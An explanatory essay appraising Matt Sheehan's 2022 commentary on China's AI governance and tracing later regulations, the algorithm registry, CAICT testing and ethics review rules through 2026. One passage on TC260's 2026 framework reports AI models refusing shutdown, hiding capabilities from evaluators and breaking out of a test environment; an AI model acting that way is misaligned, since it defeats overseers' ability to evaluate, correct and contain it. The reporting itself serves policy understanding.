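# Matt Sheehan's "China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored" (2022)

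## What the essay argued and what it was responding to

On 4 January 2022 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, published *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, a short commentary on how China had begun to regulate artificial intelligence. Matt Sheehan (2022) sorted the policy documents of the previous six months into three approaches, each backed by a different Chinese body, and urged readers abroad to study them closely. Sheehan, who specialises in China's AI industry, had written about some of the same topics in August 2021 as a fellow at MacroPolo, another research group.

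The most powerful of the three bodies is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and also a Communist Party body. Its core task is controlling online content. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has its own think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which advises on policy and tests and certifies technology. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles research policy.

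### The documents of 2021

On 27 August 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which posts, videos, products or jobs a user or worker sees. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) had thirty articles. Some were openly political, requiring providers to "vigorously disseminate positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting and loyal content, and to favour approved material on front pages and in lists of trending topics. Other articles resembled EU rules. Users could switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a service had given them. Platforms could not exploit a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices, and companies that dispatched workers by algorithm had duties towards those workers. Any service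 able to sway public opinion or mobilise people had to file details of its algorithm and a self-assessment with the regulator within ten working days of launch.

A clause in Article 15 that matters a good deal for Sheehan's essay let users demand an explanation and a remedy from the provider if they believed that an algorithm had a major influence on their rights and interests. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, one of three specialists in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), thought this right would be hard to enforce. Methods for explaining an algorithm's output were immature, and Europeans had argued for years over a similar right in the EU's data protection law without settling the matter. She expected that an unhappy user of a video app like Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, could do little except turn personalisation off altogether.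 Rogier Creemers of Leiden University pointed out that the maximum fine for ordinary breaches was 30,000 yuan (about $4,600), which is very little for a company with billions in turnover. He also noted that the CAC did not intend the draft to cover government bodies' own use of algorithms.

A month later the CAC and eight other bodies issued a much broader plan, signed on 17 September and released on 29 September, according to China Justice Observer's *China to Strengthen Governance of Algorithms* (2021). The signatories included MIIT, MOST, the Ministry of Public Security and the Party's Central Propaganda Department. The plan, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), set the goal of a complete system for governing internet algorithms in about three years, which is why Sheehan calls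 it a road map. Officials were to monitor daily how companies used algorithms, set up expert teams to look for flaws in them, build a filing system, grade algorithms by risk and punish violations. They were also to press companies to disclose their algorithms' basic principles, optimisation objectives and decision standards. The plan set no deadlines apart from the three-year horizon and left the binding detail to later regulations.

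At the time, many people would have learned of this plan as a censorship story. Shen and Qu's South China Morning Post article, *China draws up plan to bring algorithms under state control*, reported it as a sign of tightened censorship. The plan's text supports this reading, since it makes "positive energy" the general requirement and lists ideological security first among the things that algorithms put at risk. It also contains the passages on fairness and explanation that interested Sheehan.

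CAICT's work was more technical. In July 2021 it and JD Explore Academy, a research arm of the e-commerce company JD, released what Sheehan calls China's first white paper on trustworthy AI. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that translated the paper, dates it to 9 July. The term "trustworthy AI", already popular in Europe and the United States, has no agreed definition. Sheehan uses it for the more technical side of AI governance, such as testing systems for robustness, bias and explainability. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recommended privacy-protecting techniques such as federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. It also recommended new legislation, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence.

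Sheehan had written about the white paper when it was new, in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021). The white paper listed five marks of a trustworthy system: reliability and controllability, transparency and explainability, data protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusiveness. He found that the list matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly, so the principles were hardly new. But he was impressed that CAICT was already testing products. It had opened an evaluation programme in April 2021, before the white paper came out, and in November it and the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a government-sponsored industry body, issued the first certificates, for facial recognition systems.

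The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published two texts. The first, dated 28 July 2021, was *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021). Sheehan fairly calls these "guidelines", though in January 2022 they were still a draft out for comment. They were also somewhat firmer than his summary suggests. Institutions working on AI "shall" set up ethics review committees, and the listed penalties go as far as a permanent ban from the research in question. But universities and companies had primary responsibility for investigating violations, so Sheehan is right on his main point, that MOST relied on people to supervise themselves.

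The second text came on 25 September from an expert committee under the ministry. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) contained six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones, covering AI from research through supply to use. Under these norms, for example, people should be able to shut down an AI system at any time, and humans should bear final responsibility. The text contained no penalties or other means of enforcement.

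### The argument

Sheehan argues that anyone who wants to compete with China's AI industry, cooperate with it or just understand it has to know the rules it operates under, whatever they think of the state that wrote them. He begins by conceding to sceptics that China has used AI for mass surveillance, which makes it tempting to see the new rules as a fig leaf over human rights abuses. He never argues that the rules will restrain the surveillance, and he would have had trouble doing so given what Creemers had pointed out about government use.

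The claim is stronger for being modest, because a reader can believe that the rules do nothing about the police and still accept that they change what a video app or a delivery platform has to do. The argument does depend on the rules binding companies in practice, which nobody could know in January 2022. A year and a half later, in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) himself set out a version of the sceptical view that is harder to answer, that Xi Jinping and the Party can disregard their own rules whenever they like, so their wording is unimportant. The 2022 essay contains no direct reply to that view.

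He then compares the three approaches by how mature they are and how much bureaucratic weight their backers carry. The CAC ranks first on both. CAICT's testing work is at an early stage, both technically and as regulation. CAICT sits under a powerful ministry, MIIT, and outsiders often take its views for the ministry's, but MIIT's own leadership had issued nothing on trustworthy AI. MOST's approach is the lightest of the three. Sheehan likens it to the AI principles that UNESCO and the OECD publish and encourage others to adopt, and he thinks it is an odd fit for a country whose government was taking an increasingly hands-on approach to technology. He does not say outright whether CAICT or MOST ranks second.

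Sheehan sees the three initiatives as both competing and complementary. Chinese ministries compete hard to have the central leadership adopt their initiatives as national policy. He thinks the CAC is clearly ahead because it has the most power and its approach is the most developed and the closest to the political mood. Yet he also thinks it cannot succeed alone. The CAC can order a company to explain its algorithm, but someone has to decide what counts as an adequate explanation and how to test for one, and CAICT will probably develop the tools for this. Many practical problems will first come up in the company ethics committees that MOST was promoting.

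Sheehan's evidence for cooperation is the three-year road map. The CAC was clearly its lead author, but he notes new references to "trustworthy" algorithms and company ethics committees, and infers that the other two ministries, MIIT and MOST, probably asked for them. Both ministries signed the document, which is consistent with his inference but doesn't confirm it. DigiChina's English translation uses "reliable" instead of "trustworthy" and omits the ethics reference. The Chinese text roughly matches Sheehan's description, though it tells companies to establish an ethics review *system* and doesn't mention committees.

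He adds that the balance of power could shift. The CAC has traditionally regulated the internet, and as rules extend to self-driving vehicles or medical AI, a ministry like MIIT may have a chance to take over.

In the last part of the essay, Sheehan considers what China's initiatives could mean for other countries. European regulators had long debated a right to explanation, and if the CAC followed through, China would be trying something like it on a very large scale. Sheehan writes that CAICT's certificates are probably nowhere near good enough for decisions about deploying weapons, but that governments that may soon be negotiating over autonomous weapons could benefit from knowing early how Chinese institutions think about testing. He ends by arguing that if China's attempts to rein in algorithms succeed, they could give it a kind of soft power over how other countries regulate AI.

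### The claims that later events can test

Much of the essay is description that readers can check against the documents. It makes fewer forecasts, and Sheehan hedges most of them. The line beneath the headline makes a stronger claim than the text does, that the three approaches "will profoundly shape" how algorithms are regulated in China and around the world. It is fairer to judge him by the body of the essay, which makes the following claims.

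| Claim | How Sheehan qualifies it | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The CAC is ahead of the other two bodies | It "appears" to have the clear upper hand | Who drafts and leads later AI rules |
| The CAC will need CAICT's tools | Tools or certificates for explainable AI are "likely" to come from CAICT | Whether companies use CAICT's tests to satisfy the CAC |
| Practical problems of trustworthy AI will surface first in company ethics committees | No hedge: many "will" | Whether companies set up such committees, and what these handle |
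| An MIIT policy on trustworthy AI would show momentum behind CAICT's approach | No forecast of whether MIIT will issue one | Documents from MIIT's leadership |
| CAICT's testing lays the foundations of China's wider AI regime | "If successful", it "could" | Whether binding rules come to rest on its tests |
| Certification speeds up work on interpretability, or turns into rent seeking | Either "could" happen, depending on technical rigour | What the tests measure, and who pays for them |
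| MOST's light approach falters | Its mismatch with Chinese practice "could" undermine it | Whether MOST's ethics rules stay voluntary |
| Rules for vehicles or medical AI favour MIIT | They "may" create an opening | Which ministry writes those rules |
| Explanation duties push companies towards new disclosure and interpretability methods | "If put into practice", they "could" | New methods that companies can trace to the rules |
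| China's experience informs Europe's debate on the right to explanation | It "could", if the CAC follows through | European regulators or scholars drawing on Chinese results |
| China gains regulatory influence abroad | It "could", if its attempts to rein in algorithms succeed | Foreign rules that borrow from Chinese ones |

These forecasts are not all of the same kind. The one about certification covers both a good outcome and a bad one, so almost no outcome could prove it false, and it is better read as a question about CAICT. The one about MIIT offers a signal to watch for but no prediction. The claims about interpretability, Europe and foreign influence are conditional. If their conditions aren't met, for example because the CAC never presses companies for real explanations, the claims would be untested rather than wrong. The essay's most direct predictions concern the CAC's lead, its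 dependence on CAICT and the role of company ethics committees.

Sheehan worked from the August draft, which was out of date by the time his essay appeared, and this particularly complicates his claims about explanation. The CAC had adopted a final version at an internal meeting on 16 November 2021, and the heads of four agencies, including MIIT, had signed it on 31 December. The web page carrying the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) is time-stamped 10:02 on 4 January 2022, the date of the essay. If that is Beijing time, it was still the evening of 3 January in Washington, presumably too late for Sheehan to revise the essay. The final text adds ethics review to providers' duties, which fits his account of the three approaches borrowing from one another. In the clause he had singled out, providers whose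 algorithms have a major effect on users' rights must still explain themselves and bear liability according to law, but the final version drops the user's express right to demand an explanation and the word "remedy", which Sheehan had quoted.

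## The internet regulator's rules, from recommendation algorithms to chatbots

In the eighteen months after Sheehan's essay appeared, the CAC led two more binding AI regulations, both built on the mechanisms of the recommendation rules he had written about. This is good evidence for his claim that the CAC was ahead of the other two bodies. There is much less evidence that the rules made algorithms easier to explain, and the CAC had to give up its strictest demands once chatbots arrived.

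### Recommendation algorithms

The regulation on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Sheehan later traced it to 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, because software was choosing what users of its news apps read. The Party saw this as a threat to its power to set the public agenda, and much of the final text addresses that threat. Platforms must "uphold mainstream value orientations", and their staff must manually intervene in lists of hot topics to make them reflect government priorities.

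The drafters added other provisions along the way. They wrote the clauses on workers in response to Chinese academics and journalists who had documented the dangerous conditions that algorithms created for food delivery couriers. The government's 2021 campaign against big technology companies led to the limits on price discrimination and a ban on anticompetitive uses of algorithms. Companies also may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending. The final rules let users turn off recommendations and control their tags, as the draft had proposed. Sheehan's 2023 paper also lists a right to an explanation, which slightly overstates what remained of that clause.

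The off switch is the regulation's clearest practical result, much as Toner had expected. In a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Scott Singer and Sheehan credit the regulation with pushing platforms to add one. They think many of the other provisions, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. But a vague duty may still make a company cautious when the regulator alone decides what the duty means.

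### From deepfakes to chatbots

The CAC published its next draft rules on 28 January 2022, less than a month after the essay. They covered "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, had popularised the phrase as a harmless-sounding substitute for "deepfakes". Under the final regulation, providers must put a conspicuous label on synthetic content that might mislead the public. Users must register under their real names, and platforms must prompt them to get consent from anyone whose personal information they edit. The regulation bans using these tools for fake news. Providers must also file with the algorithm registry, the database that the recommendation rules created.

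The CAC and two ministries signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As written, the rules already covered most generative AI, but CAC officials still decided they needed another regulation. Labels make sense on faked videos but do little about what a chatbot writes, and the rules did not cover services that ran offline.

The draft on generative AI followed on 11 April 2023. It covered nearly the same applications and used the same registry, but it added two requirements that no chatbot developer could have met. Providers had to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which for a large language model means text from millions of websites. The model's output also had to be "true and accurate", although all such models sometimes generate false statements.

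Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its Ernie Bot chatbot a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for similar changes. The final version, the Interim Measures of July 2023, covers generative AI services offered to the public and is much looser on both points. Providers must take effective measures to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data, and to make generated content more accurate and reliable. A single false answer would have been a breach under the draft, but under the final text a provider is in breach only if it failed to take proper measures. The revision kept the duties on political content, so companies gained very little room on censorship.

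The signatures on the Interim Measures also complicate Sheehan's ranking of the agencies. The CAC signed first, but the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, signed second, ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a partial measure of influence and see the NDRC as a challenger to the CAC's dominance. In his 2022 essay, Sheehan considered MIIT and MOST as possible rivals but did not mention the NDRC.

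### How filing came to work like licensing

The CAC has reused the registry more than any other part of the 2022 rules. A company must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization", but the regulations define neither term. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), the duty in practice covers every AI service open to the public in China, including services developed abroad. Each algorithm needs its own filing, so some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app.

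When the CAC published the first thirty entries in August 2022, they contained so little that outsiders could easily have dismissed the whole system. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, looked instead at the screenshots in the user manual for companies, and found that the state was collecting a good deal more than it published. Combined with the later account by Pi and colleagues, the division looks like this:

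| Subject | What the company gives the CAC | What the CAC publishes |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Business licence, identity papers of the legal representative and of the employee responsible for the algorithm, a letter of commitment | Company name |
| The algorithm | Each training dataset and its source, any use of biometric or other personal information, a security self-assessment | Name, category and filing number |
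| The product | Its functions and how users reach them, monthly active users, personalisation controls, protections for minors | Product name and main purpose |
| A large model | Service agreement, rules for labelling training data, lists of blocked keywords, test questions | None of this |

Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over the code itself, as some observers had assumed.

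The Chinese word for filing, *beian*, means putting something on record, and developers of ordinary recommendation algorithms do it through an online form. The Interim Measures led to a heavier procedure for large models. The developer also deals in person with the local CAC office, which consults and tests repeatedly before it accepts the filing. Pi and colleagues find no explicit legal basis for this offline stage. But a company that launches without a filing number is breaking the law. It risks a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible, and some app stores will not list a new app without a number. Officials can therefore act as a licensing authority by delaying acceptance until they are satisfied with a model.

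The tests come from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee with close links to the CAC. Its October 2023 draft limited objectionable material to 4 percent of training data and required acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts. The benchmark for large-model filings is now a 2025 national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which adds audits of training data and monitoring after launch. The draft's percentages show what kind of test this is, but the current pass marks may differ.

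A chatbot company such as DeepSeek must name a responsible employee and complete the CAC's self-assessment template for generative AI services, which concentrates on national security, misinformation and harmful output. The template for recommendation systems focuses more on bias, manipulation and the user's autonomy. A company that has trained its own model, as DeepSeek has, must also submit its blocked keywords and test questions and satisfy the CAC's local office. Once it has its filing number, it must report any change in the filed information within ten working days. A smaller firm that builds an app on a model already on file only has to register with the local office.

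DeepSeek has two entries in the registry. The earlier one appeared in the batch that the CAC released in June 2024, seven months before the company's breakthrough. Anyone who opened that file could have seen the name but would have learned almost nothing about the model. They would also have had to know where to look, because the CAC publishes its batches as Word documents and offers no search page.

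The algorithm registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, and about 67 percent of the entries concerned generative AI services. Large-model filings are counted separately and are far fewer. Singer and Sheehan give 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice of completed filings, puts the total at 1,245 on 31 October 2026, plus 955 apps that had used the easier route. On these figures, the CAC has accepted about 43 models a month since the start of 2025, more than twice the rate of 2024. Singer and Sheehan read the earlier rise as a sign that the state has grown confident it can control what chatbots write. That may be right, but without a count of refusals and withdrawn applications, we can't rule out that more companies are simply applying.

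### Whether the rules made algorithms explainable

For anyone who hoped, with Sheehan, that the duty to explain would lead to new interpretability methods, the early public filings were discouraging. Weibo, a social media platform similar to X, described the algorithm behind its "hot search" list as a sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by a coefficient:

hot search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

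As Sheehan and Du point out, someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this formula. It does not show how Weibo measures any of the terms. It also has no term for the manual intervention in hot topics that the same regulation requires, so even a reader with all the numbers could not work out why a topic had vanished from the list.

The confidential part of a filing is more informative, but a list of datasets still doesn't explain why one courier got a particular route. It is also unclear how much officials could do with a better explanation. At an early meeting about the filings, ByteDance's staff reportedly "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to help CAC officials understand them. This anecdote comes from a single press report and dates from the registry's first year, so it is weak evidence of the CAC's expertise today. Singer and Sheehan believe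 that such contacts taught the regulators which information was useful and which interventions were technically possible.

The comparison with Britain is more recent and more systematic. The British register covers algorithms used by central government and some other public bodies, and it had about eighty records in 2025. Departments publish their full submissions in a searchable database, but nobody outside the department checks them, and departments face no penalty for failing to file. One record, for a police tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse, lists 46 risk factors and includes a commitment to complete an impact assessment before the tool is used. By 2025 the police had shelved the tool, but the record didn't mention this or contain the assessment.

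A British citizen can therefore read far more about an individual system than a Chinese citizen can, but a Chinese regulator can demand answers and block a launch. Pi and colleagues worked from published documents and could not observe how CAC officials check what companies submit, or whether the CAC has enough staff to do it. Their study therefore doesn't rule out that the CAC privately understands these systems quite well. They give no example of a company developing an interpretability method because of the rules, though they were not looking for one.

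The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260 drew up under the CAC's guidance, still lists poor explainability as a risk. According to the framework, the reasoning of deep learning systems is opaque, which makes their output hard to predict and their errors hard to trace to anyone responsible.

The large-model procedure probably made explaining how algorithms work less urgent. An official can test whether a chatbot will discuss Tiananmen by asking it several thousand questions and counting the acceptable answers, without knowing how the model produces them. The CAC's audit teams have concentrated on this kind of test. It suits a regulator concerned mainly with content, but it doesn't help users find out why an algorithm treated them as it did.

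### Tightening, loosening and the rules of 2025 and 2026

Sheehan wrote his essay near the height of a crackdown that Singer and Sheehan date from 2020 to late 2022. They argue that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and relax it when they feel behind. In 2021 the economy grew by 8.4 percent and Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition, so strict rules seemed unlikely to do much harm. By mid-2023 ChatGPT had shown that China was behind in the most important part of the field, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips, and youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent. The softening of the Interim Measures fits this account well.

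This is an important qualification to the essay, which counted the CAC's closeness to the political mood among its advantages. The mood changed within a year. The CAC kept its lead partly by making concessions, and the rules companies now follow are milder than a reader in January 2022 would have expected. They are still demanding, and Singer and Sheehan call the testing requirements "highly burdensome". The cycle they describe is also based on very few turns, and they doubted that it could predict the next one, because by 2025 China had both strong AI companies and a weak economy.

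In March 2025 regulators adopted labelling rules that go well beyond those for deep synthesis. Since that September, providers have had to add visible notices to AI-generated content and embed metadata in the file. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), a guide for foreign businesses, reports that enforcement intensified in 2026 and attributes this to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. The CAC has also continued to extend the filing system. A December 2025 draft applied it to chatbots that imitate human companions, and the 133 large-model filings of September and October 2026 included one such service and three that run on phones.

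The new framework from TC260, issued in September 2026, is guidance rather than regulation, and it has a different emphasis. Its first priority is promoting innovation, and it recommends "sandboxes", supervised trials in which companies can make mistakes without the usual penalties. Much of the new material is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The framework describes models that refused to shut down, hid what they could do from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. In 2023 Sheehan doubted whether the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content. A committee under the CAC's guidance is now writing about loss of human control, which suggests that the CAC does not intend to leave that subject to others.

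China has not yet passed a national AI law. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a draft, and Sheehan thought a comprehensive law would probably follow "in the years ahead". The government then postponed the plan in favour of gradual changes to the existing rules. The idea reappeared in two official work plans of May 2026, which Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars, compares. The State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. The standing committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, listed the subject only as a preparatory item, to review when circumstances allow. On 4 November 2026, after an NDRC press conference, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would accelerate the work but still had no unified AI statute.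 When the standing committee voted on a batch of laws two days later, the AI item was an agreement to set up an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

Sheehan gave no date, so the absence of a statute so far doesn't disprove his forecast. The delay has probably helped the CAC. Its regulations rank below national laws and the State Council's regulations, but without a statute they are the main rules that AI companies have to follow, and the CAC drafts them itself. A national law would have to pass through the State Council and the legislature, where the NDRC and the other ministries would have another chance to change the terms.

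## Certification and ethics review, the two weaker approaches

CAICT used voluntary certificates and MOST used company ethics committees, both weaker tools than the CAC's binding rules. Sheehan ranked both approaches behind the CAC's in 2022, and they are still behind. But ethics review has become much firmer than he expected, and MIIT has taken over much of what MOST started.

### What CAICT tests and what a certificate is worth

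CAICT does its certification work through the AIIA, which was founded in 2017 and brings together private companies, state-owned enterprises, universities and government. They evaluate products ranging from deep learning software frameworks to facial recognition turnstiles (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*). A certificate, such as those issued for facial recognition in November 2021, does not fully protect a company if a regulator later objects to its product. Companies want certificates because the tests give them some indication of what future rules will require, and because certification helps them sell to government buyers.

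This sales advantage lends some support to Sheehan's worry about rent seeking, in which an agency profits from controlling a procedure that improves nothing. If a certificate helps companies win public contracts, they will want it even if the test behind it is poor.

CAICT has at least published some unflattering test results, which an organisation that only wanted to sell its approval would have little reason to do. In July 2025 it published safety assessments of fifteen coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports that all fifteen models had a rate above 10 percent in CAICT's tests of how often models hallucinate, or make things up.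 CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent when testers tried to provoke it.

However, CAICT has anonymised most of its results, so a buyer often can't tell which product failed. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the quality and nature of safety evaluations by CAICT and similar bodies as "sometimes unclear". Even Ding, who follows the tests closely, once concluded that they had narrowed mostly to hallucinations, because he had missed the coding assessments.

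For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and would then issue certificates and publicise results. The round covered AI smartphones and development platforms as well as models. Companies volunteer for the tests, so those that expect to do badly can presumably stay away. Ding does not mention what CAICT charges, the most useful fact for judging whether this is rent seeking. CAICT does seem to be doing real testing, and the more obvious weakness is that the public learns little from it.

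The benefit that Sheehan hoped for, faster progress on interpretability, is less evident. The tests that Ding describes mostly check for bad behaviour, which a developer can often reduce without understanding how its model works. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reports that CAICT added tests for risks from the most advanced models in February 2026. These tests probably have the same limitation.

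The CAC has not required companies to get CAICT's certificates either. For chatbots it relies on TC260's content tests, and the deep synthesis rules let a company do its own security assessment or hire a third party. AI Safety in China describes CAICT as central to national AI standard-setting, so some of CAICT's methods may reach the CAC indirectly. This still falls short of Sheehan's forecast that CAICT would supply the tools or certificates for explainable AI.

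### The committee the CAC asked for in 2019

The essay describes the CAC and CAICT as each championing its own approach, but Sheehan's 2024 paper reports an earlier link between them. In early 2019, almost three years before the essay, the CAC told the AIIA to create a Cyberspace Technical Committee to study AI's role in online content. CAICT led the committee, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners.

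The committee spent its first year on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and software for detecting illegal content. It drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data, respect their right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation algorithms in news and finance. By 2020, well before the facial recognition certificates and before the CAC published its draft rules, the AIIA had turned some of these requirements into a certificate for "trustworthy" news recommendation systems. The committee also collected examples of deepfake software from companies and began working out how to evaluate detection tools.

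The two approaches were therefore connected from the start, and CAICT's certificates were partly a by-product of the CAC's preparations. This doesn't fit well with Sheehan's account of separate camps, but it supports his view that the CAC could not succeed alone. He described the CAC's reliance on CAICT as still to come, though some of it had already happened. It is unclear how much the committee influenced the final regulations. Sheehan credits it with letting the CAC learn about the technology and try out possible rules, but he doesn't trace particular articles of the regulations to it.

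Ministries compete, as Sheehan wrote in 2022, but they also cooperate, and much of their competition takes place while they work on regulations led by the CAC. The CAC's own staff have limited technical and legal expertise in AI, so they may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation, including some from think tanks under MIIT or MOST. The CAC circulates the text to other ministries both before and after the public comment period. Some of them sign the final version, and they can ask for something in return. For example, the ban on using algorithms for unfair competition was not in the August 2021 draft but appeared in the final text, which China's antitrust authority co-signed. Sheehan thinks the authority most likely asked for the ban.

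The same network has since moved on to the safety of large models. In September 2023 the AIIA founded a Safety and Security Governance Committee under Shi Lin, the CAICT director who had led the 2019 committee, and that December it previewed a framework for managing AI risks. A year later it released voluntary promises, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Under the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, companies are to put a named leader in charge of safety, set up specialist teams and have experts try to break their models before release.

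In 2025 companies repeated the promises, slightly expanded, under China's new network of AI safety bodies, which includes CAICT. AI Frontiers describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round, though a reader disputed that interpretation in a comment. The promises are voluntary, and signing them does not show that a company has kept them.

### How ethics review became compulsory

Sheehan had doubted whether MOST's light approach suited China. Less than three months after his essay, on 20 March 2022, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology, based on MOST's draft of July 2021. This gave MOST the kind of endorsement that Chinese ministries compete for. According to Sheehan's 2023 paper, the opinions singled out AI, medicine and the life sciences for special attention.

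MOST had much less success with rules for algorithms. It signed neither the recommendation rules nor the deep synthesis rules. Sheehan attributes this to its focus on research and development, which makes it a poor fit for regulating online content. He expected MOST to become more prominent as regulators turned to how companies train their models, and it did sign the Interim Measures in 2023, which is consistent with that.

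MOST's main achievement came that autumn, when it and nine other bodies issued general rules for ethics review, in force from 1 December 2023. The nine included MIIT and a committee of the Central Military Commission, but not the CAC. Article 4, in CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), requires an organisation working in AI, medicine or the life sciences to have an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in ethics or law and people from outside the organisation. It must also register on a national platform and report to it every year.

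MIIT then took the lead on rules specific to AI. Its August 2025 draft listed it first among eleven issuing bodies, with the CAC second and MOST fourth. The draft required only organisations with "the necessary prerequisites" to set up a committee, in the wording of CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). MIIT and nine other departments adopted the final measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and released them at the start of April.

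The final text drops the phrase about prerequisites. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises it as requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees. The articles themselves are a little narrower. Article 9, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 rules, which covers only sensitive research. An organisation without a committee can also send its projects to an outside "service center" for review.

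Suppose a company wants to develop software that decides, with almost no human involvement, which emergency patients doctors should treat first. Before starting, the project leader must give the ethics review committee a plan covering the data, how the algorithm works, who will use it, the ethical risks and what to do in an emergency. At least five members meet to consider whether the project benefits people, whether the data and design are fair, whether users can control the system, whether it is transparent and explainable, whether its logs allow someone to trace responsibility, and whether it protects privacy. They normally have thirty days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

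This company would also need outside review, because its software is on a list of three kinds of high-risk work:

- systems joining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to sway public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk

The 2023 rules had nearly the same three entries. For a private company, the provincial authorities would organise a panel of at least five experts to check the committee's decision within another thirty days. If the project went ahead, the committee would normally have to review it again at least every six months.

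A public chatbot could easily fall under the second heading, but Article 26 may exempt it from the expert panel's check. The exemption applies to services that already have to register or file under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, if those procedures include ethical requirements. The CAC's own procedure can therefore replace the strictest part of ethics review for the products the agency cares about most.

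The rules are vaguer about penalties than about procedure. The 2023 rules list breaches such as forging documents, starting without approval and going beyond what a committee approved, but leave the punishment to other laws. The 2026 measures do the same, citing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The 2023 rules also make organisations primarily responsible for investigating their own violations, though a higher authority investigates when the organisation itself or its leaders are suspected.

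Sheehan's description of companies supervising themselves is still partly right, since a company's own committee reviews its projects. But the government now requires many companies to have such a committee, and specifies what it must examine and when outsiders must check its work. His doubt about MOST's approach was reasonable in January 2022, and the state dealt with the mismatch by making the approach stricter.

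It is harder to judge Sheehan's forecast that many practical problems of trustworthy AI would first surface in these committees. The rules do assign the committees questions about fairness and explanation, but they don't require anyone to publish individual decisions, so outsiders may never learn which problems a committee found or whether it stopped anything.

### What MIIT has gained

Sheehan wrote in 2022 that a policy on trustworthy AI from MIIT's own leadership would be a strong sign of momentum behind CAICT's approach. The 2026 measures come close to that. MIIT led them and has the power to interpret them, and trustworthiness is among the review criteria. Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, presents them as a framework for trustworthy AI. The measures also call for more testing and certification services and encourage organisations to have their ethics management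 certified. However, they came four years later and concern ethics review, which Sheehan had treated as MOST's responsibility. MOST still coordinates science ethics overall, while MIIT and other departments are responsible for AI.

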